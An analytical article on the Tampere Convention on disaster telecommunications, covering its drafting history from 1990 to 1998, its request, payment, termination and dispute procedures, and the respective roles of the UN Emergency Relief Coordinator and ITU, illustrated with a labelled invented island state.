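# The Tampere Convention on emergency telecommunications and its record in practice

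## Why disaster relief needed a telecommunications treaty

The *Tampere Convention on the Provision of Telecommunication Resources for Disaster Mitigation* is a treaty for getting radios, satellite terminals and their operators across borders in disasters. A conference of governments in Tampere, Finland, adopted it on 18 June 1998, and it entered into force on 8 January 2005. Its seventeen articles cover how one state may ask another for telecommunication assistance (equipment, staff, spectrum, network capacity or other help that lets people communicate), what legal protection the helpers receive, and how governments should loosen rules that would otherwise stop foreign radios at the airport. *International regulation of telecommunications in disaster relief* (2021), by the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC), describes it as the first global treaty to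 set out a comprehensive framework for cooperation on telecommunications in disasters.

### Radios at the border

A large disaster cuts telephone service when most people need it. Cables break and exchanges lose mains power. The lines and exchanges that survive soon overload, because engineers design public networks for only some subscribers to talk at once. Wood (1996) warned in *Disaster Communications*, a training manual for small relief organisations, that mobile phones were nearly as vulnerable, since they depend on the same underlying network and on base stations close to the disaster. Newer technology could make things worse if a country routed all its international traffic through one satellite earth station, because damage to one antenna could then cut it off entirely. This happened to the Indian Ocean islands of Mauritius and Rodrigues during cyclone Hollanda in February 1994, according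 to ITU's *Disaster Communications Handbook* (2001).

Relief teams bring their own handheld radios to talk among themselves, and shortwave sets or satellite terminals to reach the capital and their headquarters abroad. On arrival, they are subject to the country's ordinary laws. Customs officers may want to assess the equipment. The telecommunications authority may require type approval (a check that a model of radio meets national technical rules), then a licence and an assigned frequency. Most of these rules are reasonable in normal times, because a transmitter on the wrong channel can drown out another. After an earthquake, complying with them takes hours or days that a search team cannot spare. One ITU training course describes customs officials who refuse radios that lack prior authorisation from a licensing office, even though that office may have just collapsed.

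Besides preventing interference, states have these rules because they have long treated telecommunications as a sovereign monopoly. Zhao, in *Disaster Management and the Tampere Convention*, also cites the fear that equipment will fall into the wrong hands and be used to meddle in domestic affairs. ITU's handbook attributes some of the restrictions to "paranoia". In a feature for ITU's *World Telecommunication Day*, a worker who tests communication stations in a country with an armed rebellion says he hides his walkie-talkie in his bag because the police would take him for a rebel and the rebels would take him for a policeman. The same feature describes a rescue team that leaves the airport without some of its equipment but keeps its satellite terminal because it was packed in an unmarked box.

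That rescue team seems to be more an illustration than a record of one event. The ITU course states that authorities have confiscated foreign teams' equipment and arrested their operators, but gives no date or place. So the evidence for the border problem before 1998 is mostly testimony from people who worked in relief and in radio regulation. They describe the same kinds of obstacle, and a later ITU recommendation lists them too (import bans, slow or costly customs and immigration procedures). None of this evidence shows how often teams were held up, or for how long.

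A disaster can disable the communications needed to respond to it. The earthquake that struck Kobe, Japan, on 17 January 1995 severed 478,000 telephone lines. Four years earlier, the surrounding prefecture had set up a satellite system to carry disaster reports to government offices nationwide. As Grubel recounts in *Appropriate Assistance*, the system lost mains power, and its emergency generators then failed because the earthquake had broken the pipes that supplied their cooling water. All four specialists who ran the system were trying to help relatives buried in the debris.

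After the Kobe earthquake, 76 offers of help arrived from abroad, of which Japan eventually accepted 41. The offers went to the Foreign Ministry, which was not among the 23 ministries and agencies in the emergency headquarters. It passed them to the National Land Agency, where officials argued about interpreters, lodgings and vehicles. Most embassies took the officials' requests for more time as refusals. Radio licences play no part in Grubel's account, and she is rather critical of the donors, many of whom offered things that Kobe did not need and could hardly process. Still, the case shows that a rich, well-equipped state could have no procedure for deciding whom to let in.

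### Rules for ships, but not for land

International law had given emergency messages priority since the Paris telegraph convention of 1865. The radio convention of 1906 obliged all radiotelegraph stations to put distress calls first, and after the *Titanic* sank in 1912, governments made radio equipment and a continuous radio watch compulsory on larger ships. Aircraft later received similar rules. Hans Zimmermann, an official in the UN's humanitarian office who worked on the Convention for years, traces this history in *The Impact of the Regulatory Environment of Telecommunications on Connectivity and Information*. In his view, regulators saw no need for global rules on land because they did not expect land-based emergency services to work outside their own countries. They reserved emergency frequencies in the maritime and aeronautical bands and left everything else to each national authority.

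The Red Cross movement had tried to address the problem through resolutions. Its international conference encouraged a radio network for Red Cross societies in 1965. In 1977 it recommended that governments authorise relief workers in advance to use all available communications, and in 1979 a world radio conference urged governments to assign the movement frequencies for disaster work, according to the IFRC. Advance permission, the central idea of the later treaty, had therefore been proposed two decades before Tampere, but only as a recommendation.

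### The UN bodies involved

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the UN's specialised agency for telecommunications. Its member states (193 in 2012, by ITU's count) work through it to agree on technical standards, manage the radio spectrum worldwide and support networks in developing countries. ITU cannot clear a radio through customs or license one, because those powers belong to national governments.

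The UN Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA) runs a duty desk day and night to follow emergencies, alerts possible donors, and sends small teams to help the affected government coordinate incoming aid. Earlier UN offices that did this work appear in the drafting history as UNDRO and DHA.

The Emergency Relief Coordinator is the UN official who heads OCHA and coordinates international humanitarian aid. The Convention makes this official its operational coordinator, responsible for passing on requests, keeping lists and sharing information. ITU provides the office with technical help, instead of the separate technical coordinator that was proposed earlier.

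### From Geneva to Tampere, 1990 to 1998

The UN had declared the 1990s a decade for reducing natural disasters, and in 1990 an International Conference on Disaster Communications met in Geneva. In May 1991 disaster and telecommunications experts met in Tampere and issued the Tampere Declaration on Disaster Communications. It called for a treaty and outlined some of what it should contain: an inventory of resources, fewer regulatory barriers, and easier rules on the temporary assignment of radio frequencies. Regulatory barriers are the national rules on import, licensing, spectrum, transit and entry of staff that delay telecommunication assistance. The experts also stressed that national authorities keep the primary responsibility for disasters on their territory, a principle that appears throughout the treaty's final text.

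The experts' declaration did not bind governments. The 1991 meeting had recommended an intergovernmental conference to prepare the negotiations by 1993, according to ITU's *Emergency Telecommunications* (2001), but none took place by then. The project revived in 1994, when ITU's first world conference on telecommunication development, in Buenos Aires, annexed the Declaration to its Resolution 7 and urged governments to reduce and, where possible, remove regulatory barriers. A later ITU resolution described this step as "reactivating" the process, which suggests that little had happened since the 1991 meeting. ITU's highest body, the Plenipotentiary Conference, endorsed Resolution 7 in Kyoto, also in 1994.

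Most of the drafting then took place in the Working Group on Emergency Telecommunications, an open forum convened by OCHA and its predecessors. UN agencies, the Red Cross, other non-governmental organisations, companies and academics took part. The participants included the relief workers who used the radios, many of whom did not work for a state. This helps to explain why the treaty, unusually, extends legal protection to the staff of non-governmental bodies as well as to officials.

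By May 1996 the text had reached a third draft, and that year ITU's Secretary-General circulated a first official version to all member states. Wood's manual, published in June 1996, included a draft of the convention alongside its advice on import licences and licence fees. In 1997 a world radio conference urged governments to give the project their full support. The next year, the development conference in Valletta urged them only to continue examining the draft "with a view to considering giving their full support".

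Informal consultations followed in Geneva on 27 and 28 April 1998. Delegates discussed how long an emergency lasts and pointed out that no international standard or definition existed. The conference in Tampere set no time limits, so the treaty can apply to preparations before a disaster as well as to the response, for as long as the states concerned agree. This account comes from ITU's *Annotated Text of Selected Articles of the Tampere Convention* (2007), a commentary that began as a background paper for a 2006 conference. It is one of the few records of what the drafters had in mind, since no official commentary had appeared by then.

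The final conference met from 16 to 18 June 1998 at the invitation of the Finnish government. Sources disagree about how many states came. Zhao writes that 75 countries adopted the Convention. ITU's handbook says 76 countries took part, and the annotated text also gives 76 but counts 16 of them as observers. If so, only 60 states took full part, and 75 is probably the number of states that attended, not the number that approved the text. Thirty-three states signed on the closing day.

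### Signing and joining

For most of those states, signing created no obligation to carry out the treaty. Article 12 gives a state three ways to become a party and so be legally bound by the Convention. It can sign definitively, which requires no further step. It can sign subject to ratification and then, after any approval its constitution requires, confirm its consent by depositing a formal document with the UN Secretary-General (this second step is also called "acceptance" or "approval"). Or it can accede, which means depositing such a document without having signed first. The Convention was open for signature until 21 June 2003, so a state that had not signed by then could join only by accession.

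A state that signed the Convention subject to ratification but never ratified it is only a signatory, not a party. The lists of signatories and parties differ a good deal, so a count of the Convention's members depends on which one is used. Thirty states had to consent to be bound before the treaty could enter into force, which took until the beginning of 2005.

### What the drafters left out

The Tampere Convention does not specify radio frequencies or set technical standards, although incompatible equipment was a familiar complaint. According to ITU's handbook, foreign search teams generally arrived with radios that did not work with one another's or with local networks. On spectrum, the drafters only listed restrictions on its use among the barriers that parties should reduce.

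The annotated text gives several reasons why the treaty has no specific provisions on spectrum. Such provisions would have conflicted with existing international rules, above all the Radio Regulations, the binding ITU rulebook that divides the spectrum among services. Many governments would also have found them very hard to accept, because national authorities assign the frequencies that relief teams commonly use. And technology was changing too fast for any specification to last.

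The caution looks justified, because a more modest proposal failed. In May 1997 the Working Group agreed on a plan for a few narrow frequency bands that aid agencies could share for coordination and security. It revised the plan in 1999 but could not get it through the competent ITU bodies. A list of channels in the treaty might well have caused the treaty to fail too. Without one, the Convention could help agencies bring radios into a country, but it did not make those radios compatible with others there.

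The drafters also chose the word "disaster" over "humanitarian crisis", the wider category that aid agencies usually work with, which includes war. They feared that a treaty covering armed conflict would meet resistance and might not be adopted. A government fighting an insurgency has stronger grounds than most to control who brings in satellite terminals, and even in peacetime officials worried about who might get hold of radios.

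Earlier drafts of the Convention referred to "natural disasters", but the final text is broader. It defines a disaster as "a serious disruption of the functioning of society" that significantly threatens people, property or the environment on a wide scale, whether the cause is natural, accidental or human. This covers industrial accidents and slow processes such as drought. The definition does not expressly exclude war, and one could argue that it includes a war that wrecks a country's society. But the drafting history suggests that war was not meant to be covered, and because assistance requires the requesting state's consent, a government at war can refuse it however the definition is read.

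### A framework for requests

In remarks that ITU reprinted in 2001, Fred Cate, a law professor who advised the chairman of the 1998 conference, described the resulting convention as a structure for managing requests for telecommunication assistance and for minimising the obstacles to it before disasters occur. He said it also offered a way to collect model agreements and good practice, and "the force of multinational moral persuasion". Moral persuasion is a modest claim for a binding treaty, but it fits the text, which qualifies many of its main duties with phrases such as "when possible" and "to the extent permitted by its national law".

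The Convention gives governments an agreed way to ask for help and let it in. Under Article 4, a state in need "may" request assistance, and a state that asks another party directly must inform the operational coordinator. A disaster alone does not trigger that duty. Parties agree to cooperate in sharing information about hazards, but no article obliges a government to report that a disaster has happened, so a government that stays silent breaks no rule of the treaty. The Convention also does not create a communications channel, buy satellite time or keep a stock of radios. States and organisations may list equipment with the coordinator, but they retain ownership of it.

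## How a state asks for and receives help under the treaty

Article 4 of the *Tampere Convention on the Provision of Telecommunication Resources* sets out the request procedure in eight paragraphs. Article 6 adds rules for ending assistance, Article 7 for paying for it, and Article 11 for settling disputes. The procedure consists mostly of messages, so in practice it matters who must write to whom, what the message must contain, and what happens if nobody replies.

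### Who may ask, and whom

Only a party may request assistance under the Convention. It can ask another party directly or send its request to the operational coordinator, who "shall immediately disseminate this information to all other appropriate States Parties". Asking directly saves a step when a government knows which neighbour has spare satellite terminals. The coordinator is more useful when the government doesn't know whom to ask or has only one working telephone, because it needs to send only one message.

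A state that takes the direct route must still inform the coordinator "as soon as possible". An April draft by the Working Group on Emergency Telecommunications (1996) contained no such duty, so two governments could have arranged everything without the UN's knowledge. Under the adopted text, the coordinator should learn of a request made by either route. This makes the request a formal invocation of the Convention, unlike informal uses such as citing the treaty in a letter to a customs office.

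Article 4(6) also recognises a state's right to ask aid agencies, companies and intergovernmental organisations directly for help, and their right to provide it as far as their own laws allow. The duty to inform the coordinator covers only requests to another party to the treaty, so a government could order 50 terminals from a satellite company while the coordinator went on asking other parties for the same 50.

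Agencies and companies may give help, but Article 4(7) bars them from requesting it under the Convention. An aid agency whose own radios fail must persuade the host government to ask, or find help outside the treaty. This is a limitation, because an agency in the field may well see the need before a ministry does, and nobody else can make the request if the government does not. But the rule does make clear whose job it is to ask, which the agencies' own arrangements did not. In November 2004 the Inter-Agency Standing Committee (IASC), where UN and other aid organisations coordinate, approved a procedure for activating shared communications. IASC's *Final Report of Cluster WG on Emergency Telecommunications* (2014) criticises that procedure because no individual agency was responsible for triggering a request, and because its timing did not suit sudden emergencies.

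The Convention does little to cover help from a state that is not a party to it. The Working Group's 1996 draft expressly extended its rules on supervision and legal protection to such help, but the adopted Article 4 mentions only parties, non-state bodies and intergovernmental organisations. A non-party state can still send radios, on whatever terms the two governments agree.

### What a request must contain, and who must answer

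A state requesting help must specify the "scope and type" of assistance it needs. It must also list the measures it has taken on legal immunity, import and licensing under Articles 5 and 9. The 1996 draft did not require this list. The list helps a potential helper judge, before shipping anything, whether its equipment will clear customs and whether its technicians will have legal protection. But a government that made no such arrangements before the disaster will have few measures to list. The state must supply other details only "when practicable".

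Each party that receives a request must then "promptly determine and notify" the requesting state whether it will help, and on what terms, with what restrictions and at what cost. This is the firmest obligation Article 4 places on possible helpers, but a party can meet it by refusing. The obligation applies only to parties, so companies and aid agencies do not have to reply.

A party that decides to help must tell both the requesting state and the coordinator, but a party that declines has to tell only the requesting state. The coordinator therefore may not hear about refusals, and cannot easily distinguish a government that has declined from one that has not yet read the request. This seems to be a small flaw in the design, since the coordinator's office is the obvious one to follow up on late replies.

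Assistance under the Convention requires the requesting state's consent, and that state can reject all or part of any offer. It may, for example, accept terminals but decline technicians. The IFRC reads Article 4 as also letting the receiving state choose which states or organisations to ask. Once help arrives, Article 4(8) preserves the state's right under its own law to direct and supervise it.

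These rules follow the UN's general approach to humanitarian aid. The World Customs Organization's *Model Agreement on Customs Facilitation in Humanitarian Assistance* (1996) opens by citing a 1991 General Assembly resolution, under which aid should have the affected country's consent and should "in principle" answer an appeal from it. "In principle" leaves some room for aid that a government accepts without having appealed for it. The Convention is narrower, because Article 4 contains no procedure for offers made without a request.

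### Paying for help

Article 7 allows a helper to make its assistance conditional on payment if both sides agree in writing beforehand. The agreement must state that payment is due, the amount or how it will be calculated, and any other terms, such as the currency. It can refer to published prices instead of spelling out the amount and other terms. A government that never agreed to the terms owes nothing, so it cannot be made to pay later for equipment it thought was a gift. Once the helper presents a bill under an agreement, the requesting state must pay promptly and may not block the transfer of the money abroad.

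Parties must consider eight listed factors when deciding whether to charge and how much. These include the impact of the disaster, the affected state's capacity to respond and the needs of developing countries. UN humanitarian principles come first on the list, though the 1996 draft did not mention them. No factor caps the charge or rules out charging a poor country. The article also covers paid help from companies and agencies if the requesting state has consented and the helper has notified that state that it will follow Articles 4, 5 and 7.

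Negotiating prices while the networks are down can delay help, so Article 7(4) requires the coordinator to develop, with the parties, a model payment agreement that governments can use as a starting point. Seven years after the Convention entered into force, South Asian telecommunications regulators apparently had no such model to work from. *Emergency Telecommunication* (2012), a report by their regional council, SATRC, recommended that members ask the coordinator to devise a clear one that lists the equipment subject to charges, with approximate rates at cost or, on a reciprocal basis, at zero. The report says the coordinator "may" develop the model, but the treaty says "shall".

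### Ending help, and arguing about it afterwards

Either side can end the assistance at any time by written notice, so the helper can withdraw its terminals while the networks are still down. IFRC's *Tampere Convention* (2021), a summary of the treaty's main provisions, is therefore only partly right that recipient states have "full control" over the start and end of assistance.

After the notice, the two states must consult on an orderly end and bear in mind the risk to human life. The consultation may affect the timing, but it does not cancel the notice. This should reassure a government worried that a foreign team might stay too long, but it is less reassuring for a hospital that depends on the link. The Working Group's draft was milder, since a state could only "request" termination, and only after "appropriate consultations". The state that ends the assistance also notifies the coordinator,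 who helps wind it up if asked. The treaty's terms continue to apply afterwards, so the requesting state must still return the equipment. ITU's annotated text traces the clause on the treaty's continued application to the Geneva consultations of April 1998.

Article 11 covers disputes. One party sends another a written declaration that a dispute exists, with a copy to the UN Secretary-General, and the two begin consultations. If they have not settled within six months, they may ask a third party for its good offices, meaning non-binding help in reaching an agreement. The third party can be another state, an intergovernmental organisation or a non-governmental body, and it has a further six months. If that fails, either state may request binding arbitration. It may also take the dispute to the International Court of Justice, but only if both states have accepted the court's jurisdiction over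 such disputes. If neither side seeks good offices, the text appears to allow arbitration after the first six months.

The article does not specify who appoints the arbitrators or which rules they follow. A company or aid agency cannot use the procedure itself, but the party where it is headquartered may take up its claim against the requesting state.

On joining, a state may also declare that it does not accept arbitration, the court, or both, and other parties then have no obligation to use the excluded procedure with it. Colombia, Venezuela and, in June 2025, Saudi Arabia have rejected both, according to the entry *Tampere Convention on the Provision of Telecommunication resources* in the Dutch government's treaty database. ITU treats such opt-outs as routine. Its guide for prospective members, *How to become a party or be bound by the Tampere Convention* (2025), reprints the Colombian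 and Venezuelan texts as examples of how to word a reservation. A dispute with one of these states can be settled only by negotiation, unless that state agrees to another procedure. Even where arbitration is available, it takes six months to reach an arbitrator, so the procedure is of no use during the disaster and suits later disputes over unpaid bills or missing terminals.

### One request, message by message

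Oruva, an invented island state, is a party to the Convention. A cyclone has knocked down its mobile masts and cut its only undersea cable. Its disaster office wants 20 satellite terminals, one for each district, and four technicians to set them up. The quantity is realistic, since Fiji received 20 satellite phones and five broadband terminals from ITU after Cyclone Winston in February 2016, according to ReliefWeb's *ITU Provides Emergency Telecommunication Equipment*. Two other invented parties, Norland and Estmark, have equipment to spare.

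| Message | Sender and recipient | Legal basis | Where it can stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Request for 20 terminals and four technicians, with a list of the import and licensing rules that Oruva has waived | Oruva's communications ministry to the operational coordinator | Article 4(1) and 4(2) | The ministry has no working link abroad, or Oruva registered a different authority with the coordinator. The cabinet has not approved any waivers. |
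| 2. Circulation of the request | Coordinator to the other "appropriate" parties | Article 4(1) | The coordinator has to judge which parties are appropriate. Some contact details are out of date. |
| 3. Offer of 12 terminals and four technicians, free of charge | Norland to Oruva | Article 4(3) | Norland's foreign ministry must first find out what its civil defence agency has in stock. |
| 4. Offer of ten terminals for rent at a published rate | Estmark to Oruva | Articles 4(3) and 7(1) | Estmark's finance ministry must approve the terms. |
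| 5. Notice of the decision to help | Norland and Estmark, separately, to the coordinator | Article 4(4) | Parties that decline owe the coordinator no message, so it does not know whom to chase. |
| 6. Acceptance of Norland's whole offer and of eight of Estmark's ten terminals | Oruva to Norland and Estmark | Article 4(5) | Oruva's security service wants to vet the technicians. |
| 7. Written payment terms for the eight terminals | Agreed between Estmark and Oruva | Article 7(2) and 7(3) | The two sides disagree about the currency, or nobody with authority to sign is within reach. |
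| 8. Notice that assistance will end | Oruva to Norland and Estmark, and to the coordinator | Article 6(1) and 6(3) | Talks about the handover drag on. Norland or Estmark may already have withdrawn. |
| 9. Declaration of a dispute over three missing terminals | Estmark to Oruva, with a copy to the UN Secretary-General | Article 11(1) | Six months of consultation come first. Oruva may have opted out of arbitration and the court. |

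Norland can ship its terminals only after four messages: the request, its circulation, the offer and the acceptance. At half a day each, these take two days. Estmark's terminals also require a fifth document, the payment terms. If Oruva had written directly to Norland, three messages would have been enough, with the report to the coordinator sent at the same time. The terminals must still clear customs and get radio licences after the aircraft lands.

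The first request for help may be the hardest message to send, because sending it requires a working network. One of Oruva's embassies could send the request if the government had authorised it in advance.

The offers in this example cover all 20 terminals, but the treaty does not require this. If Norland had offered five terminals and every other party had promptly declined, Oruva would have been 15 short and no state would have broken the treaty.

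Oruva might do better to write to ITU, a possible helper under Article 4(6) because it is an intergovernmental organisation. In a 2019 note on its emergency staff roster, ITU describes sending satellite phones and terminals to member states that ask for them within the first 24 to 48 hours. It has since moved equipment closer to likely disasters to shorten the journey. *Pre-positioning of ITU's satellite equipment for disaster response* (Zavazava, 2024), a circular from the head of ITU's development bureau, reported rising numbers of requests and listed stores in Harare, Bridgetown and Dubai. A second circular, *Pre-positioning of ITU Emergency Telecommunications Satellite Equipment in Jakarta, Indonesia* (Zavazava, 2026), announced another store that Pacific island countries can draw on.

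A state in Oruva's position could get terminals from ITU without having joined the Convention. ITU sent the equipment to Fiji at the government's request, and Fiji does not appear on the list of parties in the Dutch government's treaty database. Membership adds the right to an answer from other parties and agreed rules for the equipment and technicians when they arrive.

### "Promptly", but no number of hours

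The Convention sets no fixed deadlines for handling a request for help in an emergency. The coordinator is to circulate the request "immediately", replies are to come "promptly", and reports to the coordinator are due "as soon as possible". The Working Group's 1996 draft already used "immediately" and "promptly", so the adopted version did not weaken an earlier limit in that draft. The Convention does set time limits for other matters. It enters into force 30 days after the thirtieth state consents, parties have 180 days to respond to a proposed amendment, and a withdrawal takes effect after 90 days.

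This looseness is defensible. A duty to provide help would commit governments to giving away equipment they might need at home, and a duty to accept it would let foreign teams in against a government's will. Few states would sign a treaty that imposed either duty. ITU's annotated text calls the treaty a compromise that had to satisfy, among others, "sovereign States with widely different national legal systems and procedures". Rahrig (2010) sees this flexibility as a strength, and argues in *Love Thy Neighbor* that each member can adapt the Convention's framework to its own telecommunications infrastructure, without "demanding compliance or a singular rigid course of action". That slightly overstates the flexibility, since the parties are bound to answer requests and obtain consent, but it describes fairly well how the treaty treats the help itself.

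A government that asks for help therefore cannot know when replies will come or whether any will be positive, so it cannot plan around the treaty. OCHA, which has to run the procedure, saw a similar problem. In April 2007, two years after the Convention took effect, *Emergency Telecommunications in Humanitarian Relief Operations* (Ghaly, 2007) presented the treaty on OCHA's behalf as a legal framework for managing requests. It also described the deployment of equipment in larger operations as ad hoc, and said a mechanism to make the process more consistent and predictable was "really needed".

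Sovereignty explains why the treaty imposes no duty to help much better than it explains why it sets no deadline for replying. A requirement to answer within, say, 24 hours would limit the parties' sovereignty very little, because they could still refuse. The requesting state would know whether to expect help, and the coordinator would know which governments to telephone. Allowing provisional answers would address the risk that officials might refuse hastily before checking their stores. A deadline might go unenforced, but the existing requirement to reply "promptly" is no easier to enforce. A party that takes two weeks to reply has probably broken Article 4(3), and the only remedy is the dispute procedure, which starts with six months of talks.

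### A right to ask, and no duty to tell

The Convention gives states a right to request help, and the procedure starts only when a government decides to use it. The Convention contains no notification duty, which would legally oblige a state to tell others about an incident whether or not it wanted help.

The treaty's many duties to notify all concern either a state's administrative arrangements or a step that it has chosen to take. Parties must tell the coordinator which of their authorities handle requests and which regulatory barriers they have reduced. They must also report direct requests, decisions to help and the end of assistance.

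Article 3 comes closest to obliging governments to warn of disasters. Under it, the parties "shall cooperate" to facilitate the use of telecommunication resources for disaster mitigation and relief, and such use "may include" sharing information about hazards and disasters. IFRC's summary overstates this by saying the parties agreed to share such information, which the article gives only as an example of how telecommunications might be used. The wording also became vaguer during drafting. The Working Group's version referred to equipment to "provide early warning of" hazards, while the final text has "provide information concerning" them, which could happen after the harm is done. Even the earlier wording did not oblige a government to warn anybody.

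If Oruva's government wants to play down the cyclone before an election, it can choose not to request help, and the coordinator then has no request to circulate.

A request may also reveal little about the disaster itself. Article 4(2) requires the requesting state to describe the assistance it needs and to give information that helps other parties judge whether they can provide it. The state does not have to report the cause of the disaster, the number of casualties or the danger to neighbouring countries. This hardly matters for a cyclone, which neighbours and weather satellites can observe. It matters more for industrial accidents, which the Convention's definition of a disaster also covers, because outsiders may learn of one only if the government tells them.

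## What the UN coordinator and the ITU are supposed to do

The request procedure depends on information collected beforehand. A ministry needs the coordinator's address, and the coordinator needs to know which office in each capital can agree to lend equipment. Before loading its radios, a relief team needs to know which ones the receiving country will admit. The Convention assigns most of this preparatory work to the Emergency Relief Coordinator, as operational coordinator, and gives ITU a supporting role.

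### The coordinator's duties

The Convention names an office, the "United Nations Emergency Relief Coordinator". In 1998 the title belonged to the UN's Under-Secretary-General for Humanitarian Affairs, but the UN could in theory give it to another official. According to ITU's annotated text, the Under-Secretary-General of the day attended the Tampere conference and accepted the role in a statement during the debate. The acceptance mattered because only states can join the Convention, and a treaty between states does not normally bind an outside organisation without its agreement.

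Seven articles give tasks to the coordinator, and six of them use the verb "shall". In Article 3, the parties only "request" the coordinator to use its "best efforts", so the office must try but does not have to succeed.

| Task | Article | Strength | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seek help from other UN agencies, particularly ITU | 2(2) | Firm | The agencies' willingness |
| Circulate requests for assistance to other parties | 4(1) | Firm, "immediately" | A request from a party |
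| Help to wind up assistance | 6(3) | Firm, if asked | Notice from the state that ends it |
| Draft a model payment agreement | 7(4) | Firm, no deadline | Consultation with the parties |
| Keep and circulate lists of national authorities | 8(5) | Firm, "expeditiously" | Notifications from the parties |
| Make available an up-to-date list of waivers and procedures | 9(6) | Firm, "regularly and expeditiously" | Notifications from the parties |
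| Draft model agreements on cooperation between states | 3(4) | Best efforts | Cooperation from the parties |
| Distribute model agreements and good practice | 3(4) | Best efforts | Material to distribute |
| Build and run systems for collecting and sharing information | 3(4) | Best efforts | Staff and money |
| Explain the Convention to states and support their cooperation | 3(4) | Best efforts | Staff and money |

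Oddly, this division gives the coordinator a firm duty to supply an up-to-date list of waivers but only a best-efforts duty to build the system that would collect them.

The firm duties also depend on the information governments send in. Article 8 requires each party to tell the coordinator which of its authorities may request, offer, accept and end assistance, and which can identify resources the country could make available. Article 9 requires it to tell the coordinator and the other parties which regulatory barriers it has reduced, what exemption procedures it offers, and what conditions apply to them.

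Oruva, the invented island state, might report that its communications ministry handles requests and that its civil defence agency knows what equipment is in storage. Its Article 9 entry might add that customs officers admit satellite terminals duty-free for 90 days with a certain form, but that encrypted radios need a separate permit. A team in Norland could then fill in the form and leave its encrypted radios at home.

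These reports go out of date when ministries merge or laws change. Parties need only "endeavour" to tell the coordinator promptly about changes to their lists of authorities. Article 9 has no matching clause, so a government that withdraws a waiver has no express duty to report the withdrawal, although its duty to report "procedures available" arguably continues. The coordinator could therefore circulate a wrong list without anyone clearly having broken the treaty. A list also cannot create a waiver, and ITU's training course on the Convention warns that customs and telecommunication officials cannot help unless national laws instruct and authorise them to.

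Article 2(3) limits the coordinator to "coordination activities of an international nature". Experts added this clause during their consultations to extend the principle of non-interference to everything the coordinator does. The coordinator can tell Norland what Oruva's import rules are and ask Oruva to apply them quickly, but has no authority over a customs officer who refuses.

The Convention also sets no contributions, creates no secretariat, and provides no budget, staff or round-the-clock desk. Someone must be on duty to circulate requests "immediately", as the Convention requires, but OCHA runs its duty desk for emergencies in general and could shrink it without amending the treaty.

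The Convention also does not give the parties a regular meeting where they could ask what the coordinator has done. Its dispute procedure covers disagreements between states, so a party cannot take the coordinator to arbitration over a missing list. A party could complain in the UN General Assembly, but few governments would spend much effort on a register of telecommunication officials. I think this gap is more serious than the choice between "shall" and "best efforts", because no one supervises even the firm duties.

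### The technical coordinator that ITU did not support

Some earlier drafts divided the work between an operational coordinator and a technical coordinator. The expert groups that discussed them thought ITU might take the technical post. ITU did not support the idea, and the drafters replaced it with a single coordinator whom ITU would assist on technical matters. ITU's annotated text, the main record of this change, gives no reason for ITU's position. Cost is one plausible explanation, since the post would have brought permanent duties without funding. ITU may also have been reluctant to have its duties set by a treaty that many of its own members might never join.

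Under the adopted wording, the coordinator "shall seek the cooperation of" other UN agencies, particularly ITU, but ITU has no matching obligation to agree. The help is to cover the lists and regulatory barriers in Articles 8 and 9, as well as technical support in general, and must be "consistent with the purposes of those agencies". ITU's own web page on the treaty similarly describes it as assisting "as requested by the Operational Coordinator".

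The ITU Secretary-General and the Emergency Relief Coordinator settled their cooperation outside the Convention, in an agreement concluded by exchange of letters in 1998. That year, ITU's Plenipotentiary Conference in Minneapolis adopted Resolution 36, which instructed the Secretary-General to work closely with the coordinator on practical arrangements for carrying out the Convention.

A single coordinator makes sense for urgent requests, since a government in trouble should not have to decide whether its problem is operational or technical. The case is weaker for the lists the coordinator must publish under Article 9, because much of the information comes from the ministries and regulators that license radios and assign frequencies. These officials deal constantly with ITU, whereas OCHA works mainly with disaster agencies and aid organisations. If there had been a separate technical coordinator,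 ITU would have been responsible for the lists. Under the adopted text, OCHA is responsible and ITU helps if it is asked and willing.

### What ITU's members have told it to do

ITU's role in the Convention comes largely from resolutions in which its conferences instruct ITU officials and urge governments to act. These resolutions can assign work to ITU's staff but cannot create new obligations for the Emergency Relief Coordinator, who works for another part of the UN.

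Resolution 36 became stronger over time. In 2002, the Plenipotentiary Conference in Marrakesh urged all member states that had not yet joined the Convention to do so, and to take "all practical steps" to apply it. The 2010 conference in Guadalajara, Mexico, said it was convinced that the Convention provided "the necessary framework" for using telecommunications in humanitarian aid, according to the ITU's text, and urged parties to work closely with the operational coordinator.

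Resolution 34 comes from ITU's development conference, a separate meeting that plans ITU's work in developing countries. The 2002 version, from Istanbul, invited the ITU Secretary-General and the Emergency Relief Coordinator to collaborate. By 2014 the resolution also required ITU's development bureau to support governments working to implement the treaty.

In practice, much of this support has been encouraging states to join. In January 2016 a forum in Kuwait called for renewed efforts towards global ratification, and a month later the head of the development bureau wrote to every member state. His circular, *Ratification of the Tampere Convention* (Sanou, 2016), enclosed a brochure with contact details for the UN's treaty lawyers and a sample of the document that authorises an official to sign. ITU was doing part of the coordinator's job here, because explaining the Convention to states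 is one of the coordinator's best-efforts tasks under Article 3.

ITU's *Resolution 34 (Rev. Kigali, 2022)* (2022), the version that the development conference adopted in Kigali, Rwanda, added a more useful instruction. It requires the head of the development bureau to support both ratification and implementation, and to report on the status of each to the next development conference. This is the closest thing the Convention has to a periodic review, but ITU conducts it, and the conference that receives the report includes many states that are not parties. Ratifications are easy to count because the UN publishes them. To report on implementation, somebody would have to find out which governments had named an authority or changed a customs rule, and the obvious source is the set of lists that the coordinator should hold.

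The Kigali resolution also "invites" the Emergency Relief Coordinator and the Working Group on Emergency Telecommunications to follow up and to continue working with ITU on the treaty. The working group could not require governments to report anything. It could draw up proposals, but other bodies had to adopt and pay for them.

The same resolution requires ITU to set up contact points at its development bureau and regional offices and to circulate their numbers. Any member state hit by a disaster can ask these contact points for direct assistance, and they coordinate ITU's help with other UN bodies. A state can use them without joining the Convention or informing the operational coordinator. A telecommunications ministry that already knows its regional ITU office may well find it more natural to write there than to the coordinator.

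ITU's *Mapping the World Telecommunication Development Conference 2025 (WTDC-25) Resolutions* (2026) lists Resolution 36 as abrogated, with a reference to the Plenipotentiary Conference of 2018. Resolution 136, which remains in force, still covers telecommunications for humanitarian assistance and in emergencies. Resolution 34 also remains in force, and the mapping places its latest version next to the abrogated text.

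### The inventory

The inventory of resources that the Tampere Declaration had called for stayed in the drafts until the end. A coordinator who knew from such an inventory that Norland kept 40 satellite terminals in a warehouse near an airport could call Norland at once, instead of circulating Oruva's request to every party and waiting.

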